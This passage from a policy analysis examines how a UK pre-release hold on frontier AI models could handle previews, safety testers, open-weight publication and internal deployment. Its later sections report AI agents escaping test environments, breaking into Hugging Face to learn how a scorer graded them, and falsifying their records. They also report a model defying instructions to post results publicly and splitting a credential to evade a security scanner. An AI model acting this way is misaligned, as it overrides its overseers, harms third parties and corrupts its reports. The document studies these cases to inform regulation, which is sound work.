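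The best argument for the exemption is that it gives defenders a head start. Mozilla used a preview of Mythos to find and patch 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox, and Anthropic expected in June that many other companies would have comparable models within six to twelve months. A two-month hold on Glasswing would have used up a good part of that head start. But the developer decides who gets early access. Anthropic said that power, water and healthcare were not well represented among the first fifty organisations, and thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would eventually need such tools. The argument also works best for computer security, where the skill that finds a vulnerability helps to fix it. It is much less clear who would use early access to prepare if a model's dangerous skill was designing pathogens.

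### Leaks and growth

Selected users can do harm themselves, or let in someone who will. David Lindner, the security chief at the software firm Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people inside the partner companies probably had access to Mythos, which made a leak nearly inevitable. He also inferred that China must have it, but that is a guess. The intruders reportedly did not use the model for cyberattacks, and they got in through an Anthropic contractor, so stricter vetting of the partners would not have stopped them. The leak is therefore more evidence of a weakness in the developer's security than of a flaw in limiting access to selected users. Lindner's estimate is still a useful warning to a drafter, because access for "fifty organisations" may mean access for several thousand people.

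A preview can also expand until it amounts to a launch. Access to Gemini went from subscribers to everyone in four days. Access to Mythos grew from about fifty organisations to about two hundred in eight weeks, and then became a standing programme with an application form. Each of Anthropic's steps had a sensible reason. If the law exempts the first step and requires no later review, the later steps are exempt too, so some proposals apply the restriction separately to each expansion of access.

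### Counting users

A numerical limit looks like the obvious answer. Suppose that access becomes release once it passes 0.1% of the developer's weekly users. For a chatbot with 1.2 billion weekly users that is

0.001 × 1,200,000,000 = 1,200,000 people,

or roughly the population of Birmingham. A new company with 50,000 users would reach its limit at 50. The percentage gives the largest exemption to the largest developer, although the danger of a new model has nothing to do with the popularity of the old one.

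A fixed number is better, and it also avoids the argument over what counts as "substantial" in Sobel's last-resort clause, but it needs a unit. Glasswing would easily stay within a limit of 1,000 organisations but, on Lindner's estimate, would exceed a limit of 1,000 people. Counting accounts is worse than either, because one account may belong to a software company that passes the model on to a million customers, or to an engineer who runs a thousand agents overnight. The law should count the individuals who can send requests to the model, directly or through someone else's product, and cap the volume of automated use separately.

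Even an accurate count of users doesn't show what kind of users they are. Twenty firms may include a bank, a water company and the operator of a power network. Anthropic estimated that, for most Glasswing partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. If the model misbehaves inside one of those firms, keeping it from more than a billion other users of the chatbot hardly limits the harm.

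Operators of critical infrastructure are the defenders who most need a preview, so the exemption can include them but limit how they use the model. For example, it can allow a water company to look for flaws by giving the model a copy of its code in an isolated environment. The hold can still cover connecting the model to the company's pump controls, because that would put an unreviewed system into service.

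### Conditions on the exemption

A cap on the number of named individuals with access would have covered Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental on its first day, whatever Google called it. Any number would be arbitrary, but an official could check whether a developer had exceeded it. The authority could raise the cap for a developer with a good reason, as Anthropic would have had.

Vetting needs a standard that the developer does not set alone. Anthropic's security requirements may have been good, but no UK body had approved them. Vetting an organisation also does not vet the staff and contractors who will log in.

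A ban on commercial use is harder to write. A ban on charging would not cover a free preview, which is valuable marketing, and it would have allowed Glasswing only until Anthropic's free credits ran out and participants began to pay. A ban on any use in business would defeat the purpose, because Mozilla and Microsoft were repairing products that people rely on. A narrower and more useful rule would bar anyone from building the model into a product or service for others during the preview. That would have stopped the coding tools that were running on Gemini before June. It would also reduce the temptation to keep a profitable programme in "limited access" for ever, since OpenAI, for example, regards sales to cyber defenders as a critical source of revenue.

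An expiry date on a preview forces the developer to apply for clearance or switch it off. A 90-day limit would have been long enough for Google, which went from experimental release to general availability in 84 days. Google also released at least three previews between April and June, and if each new version restarted the clock, the limit might never take effect. The period should therefore run from the first outside access to any version.

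None of these conditions is enough alone, but together they suggest a two-part rule. Access that anyone can sign up for is release, whatever the developer calls it. Access for selected users stays outside the hold only if the developer told the authority before the first user logged in, and only while it keeps to the cap, the security standard, the ban on product use and the end date.

### An exemption for safety testing

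Evaluators need an exemption of their own, since the review depends on their findings. A clause might read:

> A developer does not release a model by giving a person access to it if:
>
> (a) the developer has engaged that person in writing to test the model's capabilities, safeguards or security;
>
> (b) only named individuals have access, in an environment that meets the authority's security standard;
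>
> (c) nobody uses the model or its output except to carry out the test and report on it;
>
> (d) the tester does not pay for access;
>
> (e) the developer has told the authority who the tester is and when the access will end; and
>
> (f) the tester is free to give its findings to the authority without the developer's consent.

Access for AISI and the authority should be exempt without any of these conditions, because otherwise a developer could delay a review by arguing about paperwork.

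The most likely abuse is to call customers testers, which California's "primary purpose" wording makes easy. OpenAI's "alpha testers" may well have been testing Astra, but a security firm that uses Astra to search its clients' networks is testing the networks. Paragraph (c) distinguishes testing a model from using it to test something else. It would exclude most of Glasswing, whose partners used Mythos to test their own software. They would have to rely on the exemption for selected users, which has a cap and an end date.

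A developer could get round this by hiring a bank's security team as evaluators. The team would write a short report on the model, and the bank would keep the list of flaws that the model found in the bank's systems. The contract would look like one for a genuine evaluation, so the authority needs a right to see the logs and compare the team's requests with the test it was supposed to run.

A developer could also get round the restriction by recruiting a very large number of testers. Developers sometimes invite outsiders to try to break a model's safeguards, and pay them for each success. This is real safety testing, and it can find problems that a small team misses. But an open invitation could give tens of thousands of people access to an uncleared model, even with every one of them named and under contract. A developer should need the authority's permission to use more than a set number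 of testers, perhaps a hundred.

Paragraph (f) gives evaluators a right to report directly because the developer chooses them and usually pays them, so it can pick agreeable ones and bind them to secrecy. This right does not make evaluators independent, but it does stop the developer from burying a bad result. Paragraph (b) is included because the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July escaped from a test, and an exemption for testing should not excuse a developer from containing its tests.

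## Publishing a model's weights

The conditions on previews and testing all depend on the developer still controlling the model. A developer can enforce an end date by closing accounts and a cap by counting users, but it can enforce neither once anyone can download the weights. NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications policy, reviewed open weights in 2024 and found that developers who publish them can no longer control their users or see what those users do.

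According to SCL, the MPs behind *Guardrails for Growth* heard that some models cannot reliably be recalled "once widely copied". That suggests there is a short period in which an authority could still stop an accidental upload. It is very short. The French company Mistral published a model called Mistral Large 4 in October 2026, and Lautier, in *Mistral Large 4*, puts its compressed file at about 610 gigabytes. On a connection of one gigabit per second, a download takes

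610 × 8 ÷ 1 = 4,880 seconds,

or about 81 minutes. A data centre with a connection ten times faster needs eight.

A downloaded model comes with only the safeguards trained into its weights. The Russian technology site iXBT reported in *Mistral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом параметров* (2026) that Mistral had warned that the protections on its API do not automatically carry over to copies people host themselves.

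Publishing a model's weights also makes it harder to patch. A developer can correct a hosted model overnight for every customer. It can publish corrected weights too, but nobody has to install them, and an attacker has good reason not to. The developer also can't disable copies that people have already downloaded. Mistral released its earlier Mistral Large 3 with open weights (Mistral, 2025) and deprecated it on 31 October 2026 in favour of the new model, but downloaded copies will keep working for as long as anyone runs them.

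### Four possible definitions

A drafter could define the moment of publication as the upload to a public host, the first download, the transfer of a copy to any outsider, or the grant of a licence.

A rule against uploading weights to a host would restrict the developer's own act, which leaves a dated record, but it would miss other methods of distribution. Mistral published its first model in 2023 by posting a link to a peer-to-peer download, which needs no central host. The rule would also cover harmless uploads, since a developer may store the files in a private folder for weeks before opening it to the public. NTIA avoided both problems by asking whether users can download the weights "from the Internet or through other mechanisms".

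If the restriction applied only from the first download, it would apply too late, and a stranger would decide when. The developer would not have broken the law until someone downloaded the file, even if an official had already seen it online.

A rule against transferring the weights to any outsider would cover private supply to a customer, which a rule against publication would miss. Mistral Large 4 can run on a customer's own machines, according to ITPro's *Meet Le Chonk*. If a developer supplied such a copy to one bank before the review ended, it would not have published the model, but it could no longer switch the model off. The drawback is that the rule would also cover transfers to safety testers who need a copy and to cloud companies that store the model for the developer.

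A licence is the weakest of the four because it only gives permission to use the model, and anyone who has the file can use it without permission. The licence for Mistral Large 4 is a modified version of the permissive MIT licence. news.at's *Mistral Large 4* explains that anyone may retrain the model and use it commercially, but needs a separate agreement to offer it to others as a service. A standstill on "open-source release" might therefore not cover it. A developer could also put the file online with no licence, and criminals could still use it.

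### Wording from export control

The dual-use export-control regulation that the UK kept after leaving the EU counts sending software or technology abroad electronically as an export, and includes "making available in an electronic form" to people abroad. The rule therefore applies when the exporter opens access, whether or not anyone downloads the file. A standstill could use the same phrase without requiring the recipient to be abroad.

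The same body of law exempts software and technology "in the public domain", meaning made available without restrictions on further dissemination. Copyright restrictions don't count. That definition would cover weights released under Mistral's licence, whose limits on resale are arguably copyright restrictions, so a developer could not claim that a few licence terms kept its download from being public.

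Copying the exemption itself into a standstill would be a mistake, because a developer could then escape the hold by publishing the weights, which is what the hold forbids. The definition refers to material that somebody has already made available, so it should not excuse the first publication. A Dutch court took that view in 2013 under the EU regulation that the UK's is derived from. It held that virologists needed an export licence to publish research on how H5N1 bird flu could spread between mammals, although an appeal court later set the ruling aside on procedural grounds.

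*The Open-Weight Paradox* describes a US export rule of January 2025 that took the opposite approach, controlling certain closed weights but excluding published ones. The US government announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule. The exclusion made some sense in export law, because a border control achieves little once a file is on the public internet, but a standstill would apply before publication.

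### Gated downloads, cloud partners, theft and reposts

A gated download requires the user to register, accept terms or wait for approval. If software approves every applicant, anyone who fills in the form can get the weights. Even if the developer vets applicants, the weights may still leak. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers who applied, and within about a week someone had posted them on a public forum. The law should therefore treat any gated download as a release.

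Giving the weights to a cloud partner that stores them and runs the model for the developer is different from publishing them, because the developer can still have the service shut down. Microsoft was the first cloud company to serve Mistral Large 4, according to Lautier. If Mistral had given Microsoft the weights before publishing them, the law could have treated the service as API access, provided that Microsoft could not pass the weights on or use them for its own purposes.

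Theft of a model's weights should not count as a release by the developer, because the developer did not choose to share them. Developers should have a separate duty to secure the weights and report any loss immediately. A theft should not automatically end the hold, because a developer eager to release the model would then benefit from a leak. The authority should decide whether withholding the official copy is still useful.

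People unconnected to a model's developer frequently repost the model, often lawfully. Unsloth, a company that makes AI training software, soon offered versions of Mistral Large 4 compressed to as little as 233 gigabytes. Some are small enough to run on a powerful desktop computer, though nobody had publicly measured how much the compression reduced quality. A repost needs no new hold if the authority has cleared the original weights. Otherwise, the law needs an offence of knowingly spreading them, because a ban on the developer does not bind anyone else.

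A clause that handles these cases might read:

> While a hold is in force, a developer must not give a copy of the model's weights, or make one available, to anyone outside the company, whether or not the recipient must register, pay or accept terms. This does not apply to a copy that the developer gives to (a) the authority or AISI; (b) an exempt evaluator; or (c) a company that stores and runs the model for the developer and may not pass the copy on or use it for its own purposes. "Copy" includes a compressed version and any files from which a person could rebuild a working model.

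The table shows whether the developer would breach a hold under each definition.

| Release event | Gated download | Copy placed with a cloud partner | Theft | Copy reposted by a stranger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upload to a public host | Arguable | No | No | No |
| First download | Yes, once someone gets through | Arguable | Arguable, since the thief takes a copy | No |
| Transfer to any outsider | Yes | Yes | No | No |
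| Grant of a licence | Yes, if the terms include one | Usually | No | No |
| The clause above | Yes | No, if the partner only runs the model for the developer | No, but the security duty applies | No, but the stranger commits an offence if the weights are uncleared |

### Mistral Large 4 and the case for a second hold

Mistral opened Large 4 to the public through an API on 6 October 2026 and promised the weights by the end of the month. It published them on 29 October (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*), two days after the 27 October date given by Cybernews' *Mistral unveils Le Chonk as alternative to top AI models* and other outlets. Hugging Face, which hosts the files, announced them the same day in a post by merve (2026), *Welcome Le Chonk*.

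During those 23 days, Mistral monitored the public API and automatically blocked malicious requests, according to Journal du Net's *Mistral dévoile Mistral Large 4 et sa recette magique*. Security firms and public authorities tested the model through a second, private API with lighter moderation and wider cyber capabilities. This was sensible because the private version was closer to what a downloader would have. But Mistral promised the weights and announced their publication date before these tests were finished.

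If a UK authority had cleared the API on 6 October, its decision would have covered a model that Mistral never published. Mistral trained the model for three more weeks and released the improved version. The score rose from 28% to 41% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming tasks that a model carries out by typing commands. But on a test of reproducing and fixing real software flaws, which appears to be the same one both times, the reported score fell from 82% to 79%, and an authority could not have predicted either new score from the preview.

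A second hold would be justified even if the weights were identical to those already reviewed, because the first review would have assessed a service that its operator could monitor, filter and shut down. Publishing the weights removes those controls. The second review can be shorter, since the authority already knows what the model can do and can focus on what people could turn it into.

For this to work, the developer has to stop training and submit the final file. The authority can then clear only that file and record its hash, a short code computed from the file's contents that changes if anyone alters a single weight. A developer that wants to publish quickly could submit the final weights at the start and have both reviews run together. Clearance for publication should also cover the API, since holding back a hosted version would achieve little when anyone may download the model and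 host it.

### OpenAI's tests on gpt-oss

Before publishing two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b, in August 2025, OpenAI carried out much of the testing that a second review would need. Other developers had usually reported how often the version they were about to release refused dangerous requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) pointed out that a determined attacker would alter the model first, so they altered the models themselves, concentrating on the larger one.

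The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. They then trained it further in biology, giving it specialist material and a web browser, and in computer security, using hacking puzzles from competitions. They assumed an attacker with real expertise and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch.

The comparison used OpenAI's own closed model o3, with its refusals removed, to represent what an attacker might get out of a hosted model. Three open-weight models from Chinese developers (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking) represented what anyone could already download.

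The refusals were easy to remove. The refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities. Mistral Large 4 refused 96.6% of malicious cyber requests in Mistral's tests. That result is useful for judging what ordinary users could do with the model, but it is little help in judging what someone willing to retrain it could do.

The extra training made gpt-oss better at biology, but it still scored below o3 on all but one of OpenAI's own biology tests, which it led by one point. On outside tests run with the non-profit SecureBio, it was roughly level with o3 and about three to five points above DeepSeek's model. It also did worse than o3 in computer security. OpenAI had placed o3 below "High", the level at which a model could, for example, give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that gpt-oss did not reach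 that level either, according to the company's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). On most biology tests, some other open model already matched or nearly matched gpt-oss.

Wallace and colleagues did not give the rival models the same hostile training, so they probably overstated how much gpt-oss added. But attackers can keep improving their methods as long as copies exist, and no test before release can include techniques that haven't been invented yet. OpenAI also evaluated its own model, apart from SecureBio's contribution. The result on computer security is specific to gpt-oss in 2025. A year later OpenAI judged that Astra had reached a critical level of cyber capability, so the gpt-oss result doesn't show that open weights in general are safe.

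### What a reviewer should test

The reviewer should test at least two altered versions of the final file, one with its refusals removed and another that also has further training in each dangerous skill and the tools an attacker would use. The authority has to decide beforehand how much money and expertise to assume an attacker has, because a model that looks safe in the hands of a student may not look safe in the hands of a well-funded criminal group.

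AISI may not be able to do this alone, because OpenAI used the same training software that it uses for its best models, and few outsiders could match that. The developer could instead run the training to AISI's specification, while AISI observes the training and tests the result. The altered model will be more dangerous than the original, so the developer must keep it secure and not publish it. OpenAI did not release the model it altered.

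Reviewers also need to check claims about training data. OpenAI had roughly halved several sets of biology material before training gpt-oss, yet the researchers found no clear drop in its biology scores. A reviewer who assumed the filtering worked would have overestimated how much it protected against misuse.

The reviewer should also test what the model does when a user gives it too many permissions, because after publication anyone who downloads the model becomes responsible for containing it. According to Cybernews, Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice-president of science, told Reuters that Large 4 had tried to go beyond its test environment, and that the company had expected this and prevented it.

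### The case against a stricter rule for weights

For many users, it is an advantage that published weights cannot be withdrawn. Journal du Net quotes Stock saying that nobody will be able to cut off Large 4, because copies will be all over the internet. That was a strong selling point after June 2026, when the US order on foreign nationals led Anthropic to disable two models for all its customers. A British firm with a downloaded model could have kept using it. Guillaume Lample, a co-founder of Mistral, said that customers sometimes cannot get enough access to closed models to defend themselves. Mistral reported that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored near zero on one test of finding and fixing flaws because they refused the task.

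This is a very good argument against a ban. It is weaker against a hold, because a copy the authority clears in December is as permanent as one published in October. Defenders would lose the time in between, and they could lose much more if the review had no firm time limit.

Open weights also help research and competition. NTIA found that they bring less wealthy groups into AI development, spread market power and let people use a model without sending their data to another company. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* notes that independent researchers can study and stress-test the models directly. NTIA warned that restrictions could slow work on AI safety and drive talent abroad.

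Nobody has measured these benefits well. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report from the Brussels think tank CFG, cites an estimate that open science is worth €65–95 billion a year to the EU economy, but acknowledges that few studies cover advanced open-weight models. It favours matching the degree of openness to demonstrated safety. The drawbacks of a restriction also depend on its kind and size, as NTIA says. A short hold on a few frontier models would leave researchers with every model already published. The cost of testing is a fairer objection. Mistral, which raised €3 billion in September, could pay for an elaborate review, but a university could not. The authority should therefore pay some of the cost for non-commercial developers.

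Another objection is that one more model adds little risk when similar weights are already public. For example, Large 4 beat the Chinese model GLM-5.3 by only one point on Terminal-Bench. If a developer can show that an existing open model is comparable after the same hostile training, the authority should be able to finish its review quickly. But it should also compare each model with a fixed baseline. If ten releases in a row each beat the previous best by three points, each would look marginal, but the last would be 30 points above the starting point.

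Defenders of open weights can add that the worst recent incidents involved closed models. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* concedes that some of the most disturbing examples did, but argues that any compulsory review should still cover open models because their ordinary use carries foreseeable risks. Known incidents are also a poor guide to misuse, because a developer has no logs of what strangers do with its published weights, whereas OpenAI could reconstruct what its agents did at Hugging Face.

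How much a hold achieves depends partly on how far open models trail closed ones. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in October 2025 that the average lag was about three months. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* put it at four to eight months that December. Both estimates predate Mythos and Astra. They also describe general ability, so the lag in a particular dangerous skill could be longer or shorter. In October 2026, human graders preferred Claude Opus 5.5's code to Large 4's code 78% of the time, so Large 4 was still clearly behind on at least one measure.

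A short lag strengthens the case against a hold, because another developer may soon publish a similar model in a country with no such rule. But it also makes each month of delay more valuable to defenders, since a two-month hold would add two-thirds to a three-month lag. The authority would also have some warning, because a dangerous skill will usually appear in a closed model first. Mythos showed in April 2026 what the best models could do to other people's software, which gave governments several months to prepare tests for the first open model that could do the same.

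## Use inside the company that built the model

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July ran mainly on a model that OpenAI had no plan to publish, sell or preview, so a hold on outside access would not have applied to it. Some researchers therefore argue that regulation must begin earlier, when the developer's own staff start using a model.

### Defining internal deployment

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from Apollo Research, defines *internal deployment* as making an AI system available "for access and/or usage exclusively for the developing organization". Read literally, that covers an engineer testing a half-trained model. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) excludes tools that are still being built and requires that the system already be doing tasks and generating value for the company.

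Companies move into internal use gradually. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) quotes Anthropic's statement that it released several versions of Claude Opus 4.6 to its staff for "provisional internal use and evaluation" during late-stage training, and that uptake grew over time. A standstill that applied only to finished models would have missed the start of this use.

What the company does with the model's output is a better test than the date. In training, the developer uses the output to adjust the weights. In an evaluation it uses the output to measure the model, and red-teaming is an evaluation in which testers try to make the model misbehave. Deployment begins when the company relies on the output for something else. A clause might read:

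> A developer deploys a model internally when it uses the model's output, or lets its staff, contractors or automated agents use it, for any purpose other than training, testing or studying that model. Using the model to design or run a training process counts as deployment, even if the process trains that same model.

A coding agent used by all staff falls within this clause because the company keeps the code. It stays within the clause even if the engineers also report the agent's mistakes.

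An agent that trains the next model falls within the second sentence. Google DeepMind's coding agent AlphaEvolve is a good reason for including that sentence. Google said in 2025 that AlphaEvolve had improved its data centres, chip design and the training of its AI models, including the models AlphaEvolve ran on. Without the second sentence, Google could have argued that the agent was only helping to train "that model".

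An evaluation with live internet access is the hardest case. Its purpose is testing, so it falls outside the clause, but the people whose websites the model visits never agreed to take part. The exemption for outside evaluators requires an environment that meets the authority's security standard, and the developer's own tests should have to meet the same condition. A developer should get the authority's agreement before testing a model on the open internet.

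### What happened at Hugging Face

The argument for covering internal use is that companies use their most capable models internally first, that a hold on external release does not restrict this use, and that a model can do serious harm before any outside user has access. The July incident is the best evidence that such harm is possible.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the break-in at Hugging Face to training runs in May and June for several research models. On 12 May an agent in one of these runs left a note for other agents in an internal software store, which agents used to install the programs they needed. By 26 May an agent had reached the internet through the same store. In early July, heavy activity by agents crashed the store. OpenAI's security team closed a known weakness, rebuilt the store and restarted its cybersecurity tests. Agents were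 back online by 8 July, and three days later they broke into Hugging Face.

The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, gained full control of one, and obtained some private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform. They then gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. They also used four accounts on four other services, according to a statement that OpenAI (2026) updated in late July. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data.

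OpenAI invited METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, and Redwood Research, which works on controlling AI systems, to examine the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that many of the agents on the message board had been given impossible tasks, and that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to work out how the automated scorer judged them. Some recognised that the attack went beyond their assignment and joined in anyway.

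METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which set the period they examined and could remove non-public information from their report. The training incidents in May were outside that period. The investigators had to rely on AI agents to read much of the material, and they describe these agents as often unreliable. Their findings on what happened in July are much better evidence than OpenAI's account alone, but they don't establish how the behaviour began.

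The incident shows that serious harm can come before outside access. It gives weaker support for a hold on internal deployment, because the agents were taking a test and the first signs appeared in training. A law that held back staff use but exempted evaluations would not have stopped the attack. An authority can't simply hold back evaluations too, since it needs their results. OpenAI had already built new monitoring for models its staff were using, but it deliberately left those safeguards off during this evaluation to measure the models' full hacking ability, so the test was less protected than daily work.

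### OpenAI's internal pause

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a case closer to ordinary internal use. A small group of staff had access to a model that could work on one problem for very long periods and had recently disproved a conjecture in geometry. They saw it do things that OpenAI's evaluations had missed.

In one instance, OpenAI told the model to post its results only to Slack, which the company uses for messaging. The task was a public contest in training a small language model quickly, and its instructions were to post results on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a way out of its restricted environment, then posted its results on GitHub. In another instance, a security scanner blocked the model because its code contained a login credential, so the model split the credential into pieces and reassembled it later.

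OpenAI paused access to the model. It turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember its instructions over longer tasks, and added a monitor that examines the model's whole sequence of actions and can halt a session. When it replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the following weeks.

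This is good evidence that internal use creates risks that testing misses, though the known harm was slight (other contestants copied a useful method). OpenAI gave no figures for how much more the monitor caught. It also describes the GitHub upload as part of an internal evaluation, so even this example is not purely a case of internal deployment. The public learned of the pause only after it had ended.

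### How far ahead the internal models are

Companies usually have their best models before the public does. OpenAI had GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it in 2023. Pistillo also cites a METR estimate from early 2026 that internal models were about two months ahead of public ones on average. The lead matters more when staff use the model heavily. Kwon and Casper note that by January 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that AI generated about 90% of the company's internal code. That figure doesn't measure how carefully engineers checked the code or how often an agent worked alone.

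The internal version may also be more dangerous than the one the company later sells. Kwon and Casper point out that companies often use "helpful-only" models internally. These models comply with any request, and companies may let them change experimental code or start training runs, which a customer's chatbot has no permission to do.

A hold on outside release could make the internal lead longer. If the average lead is two months and a developer delays its launch everywhere for a two-month review, the company has the model to itself for

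2 + 2 = 4 months.

While the review delayed the public's access to a model, the company's staff could use that model to build its successor, which might then be ready sooner.

Stix and colleagues worry that if AI can do the work of AI researchers, the leading company could use its lead to get further ahead and would have less reason to sell its best model to rivals. They also describe models that secretly pursue their own goals while helping to design their successors. Their April 2025 report was a forecast. The agents in July did learn to falsify parts of their own records, but METR's evidence suggests that they were trying to pass a test rather than influence the next model.

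### How existing rules treat internal use

Both sides of the argument over internal use in the EU rely on Recital 97 of the AI Act. Under that recital, the duties on general-purpose models begin when the developer places a model on the market. A developer that builds its model into its own system and puts that system into service counts as having placed the model on the market. But the duties do not apply to a model used in "purely internal processes" that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights.

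Pistillo argues that the second of these rules brings most internal deployment within the Act. An agent needs tools and permissions to do useful work, so a developer nearly always builds the model into a system before staff use it. Supplying that system for the company's own use puts it into service, and the model then counts as placed on the market. He accepts that the question is still open, because "putting into service" applies only to systems and the Act excludes research done before a model reaches the market.

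The exclusion for internal processes gives a company its best argument that its internal use isn't covered. An agent that maintains the code of a paid chatbot is arguably essential to that service. An agent that tries out ideas for a model two years away probably isn't, although it may be more worrying. A UK law should avoid a test based on how close the work is to a current product.

Even where the Act applies, it doesn't make the developer wait for clearance. Developers that sign the EU's code of practice promise to develop or use a model only if they themselves judge the risks acceptable.

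California's SB 53 is clearer, because it expressly requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from internal use. They must send the state summaries of those assessments, normally every three months. Kwon and Casper note that the summaries are confidential, leave out the underlying test data and are not independently checked. The law also imposes duties when a developer uses a model "extensively" inside the company, but it doesn't define the word.

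A quarterly summary could have arrived after the break-in at Hugging Face, which happened only 60 days after the first note in OpenAI's software store. SB 53's 15-day deadline for reporting incidents is more useful, and New York's is only 72 hours, but a deadline helps only once the company recognises that it has had an incident.

The companies' own safety frameworks, which each company can rewrite, mostly address internal use through thresholds for a model's ability to do AI research. The 2025 versions from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all had such thresholds. Anthropic's was the ability to "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher" at the company. Google's top threshold was the ability to replace any team of its researchers working on AI capabilities, at about the same cost. A model can write most of a company's code, or break out of a test, without reaching either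 threshold. Meta's 2026 framework does define internal deployment, as making models available only to Meta's own personnel.

### Objections to a hold

Customers, researchers and journalists all notice a launch, but they don't see internal use. In July even the developer was slow to understand what was happening. One OpenAI team saw agents using the message board and the internet in late May, but the managers who handled the crash in July did not know how serious this was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several such signs. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI linked it to its own agents.

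An authority would therefore be unwise to rely on its own surveillance. It can still enforce a duty after the fact, as merger authorities do. In 2018 the European Commission fined the telecoms group Altice €124.5 million for taking control of a Portuguese company too early, though the courts later reduced the fine slightly. Altice had given instructions on a marketing campaign and received confidential information, neither of which the public could see. An AI authority would need similar access to internal records, and protection for staff who report a breach. It would also need logs that agents can't alter, since METR found falsified passages in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

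The second objection is that a hold would stop safety research. OpenAI found its long-running model's faults because people were using it, and it argues that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour. OpenAI has an interest in that conclusion, but its experience supports it. A ban on all internal use before clearance would have left the reviewers with only the evaluations that missed those faults.

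An exemption for safety research needs a boundary. Pistillo looks for one in REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, which places lighter requirements on scientific research than on research aimed at a product. To qualify as scientific, the work must take place under controlled conditions and involve less than a tonne of the substance a year. He suggests that the AI equivalents include studying a model's inner workings, or training a model in a closed environment to behave badly so that researchers can learn to detect such behaviour. Work that improves the company's products or training methods would not qualify.

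A test of purpose fails when the same work makes a model both safer and a better product. OpenAI trained its model to help it remember instructions, which made it safer and presumably also a better product. A requirement for controlled conditions is easier to check, because an inspector can find out which networks a model can reach and how many copies are running without having to decide what the researchers intended.

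### Google DeepMind and the UK's reach

Most frontier developers do most of their work outside the UK. A UK standstill would not have applied to OpenAI's tests in July unless the tests had some connection with the UK.

Google DeepMind is the main exception because its headquarters are in London. The UK could apply a hold to DeepMind's London staff even if the model ran on servers abroad. Pistillo finds a similar route in the AI Act, which covers organisations that use AI systems within the EU. On his reading, a foreign developer could come under the Act if its staff in Europe used an internal coding agent.

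A full hold would stop a Google researcher in London from using a model that a colleague in California could still use. Google could comply by removing the London office's access or by moving the work. The UK would lose some of its best sources of information about frontier AI without making the model any safer. A duty to notify the authority and keep records would give Google much less reason to move the work.

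### Alternatives to a full hold

*Notification* means that the company tells the authority, before staff first rely on a model, what the model can do, what permissions it has and how the company monitors it. Stix and colleagues recommend a document with similar information for the company's cleared staff and relevant government agencies. They address their proposals to companies, but Parliament could make this one compulsory. The drawback of notification is that the authority learns of a risk without gaining any power to act on it.

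*Conditions* let the work begin as long as safeguards are in place. The most valuable condition would be a duty to stop and report as soon as an agent gets out of its permitted environment, and it should cover training and testing as well as staff use. An agent at OpenAI first reached the internet without permission 46 days before the attack on Hugging Face. If the team that noticed such activity in late May had been obliged to report it, someone with the power to stop the tests would have known well before July. The duty depends on a person noticing and understanding the escape.

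*Limits on autonomy or scale* are for cases where nobody notices a problem. They could cap how many agents run at once, how long each one works without human review, or whether an agent may start a training run. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in its July experiments, and the ones that drove the attack used an exceptional amount of computing on tasks they could not solve. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Capping the effort spent on each task would have been an easy precaution. Requiring approval for each action is less reliable, because the model that split up its credential took steps that could each look acceptable.

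The table compares these rules on the three cases, with the July tests standing in for an evaluation that reaches the live internet.

| Rule | Coding agent for all staff | Agent that trains the next model | The tests in July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full hold on internal deployment | Waits for clearance | Waits for clearance | No effect, because testing is exempt |
| Notification | Starts at once, with the authority informed | Starts at once, with the authority informed | No effect, unless the duty also covers tests |
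| Conditions | Starts with monitoring and secure logs | Starts with monitoring and secure logs | Could have stopped them after the first escape |
| Limits on autonomy or scale | People approve code before the company uses it | People approve each large training run | Fewer agents, and less effort on impossible tasks |

A full hold is hardest to justify for the coding agent, because the company can withdraw it and check the code it has written, and monitored use yields evidence the reviewer needs. The case for a hold is stronger for an agent that can start or redesign large training runs without a person's approval, because its mistakes could carry over into models the authority has not yet seen. A short hold could apply only to the agent's permission to do this without approval, so staff could keep using the model for other work while the authority checked the safeguards.

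The tests need conditions and limits, backed by a power to stop them. *Guardrails for Growth*, a paper by MPs, recommended letting a regulator pause high-risk training and testing. The regulator could use that power in time only if the developer or one of its staff told it about an escape.

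## When a developer's update counts as a new release

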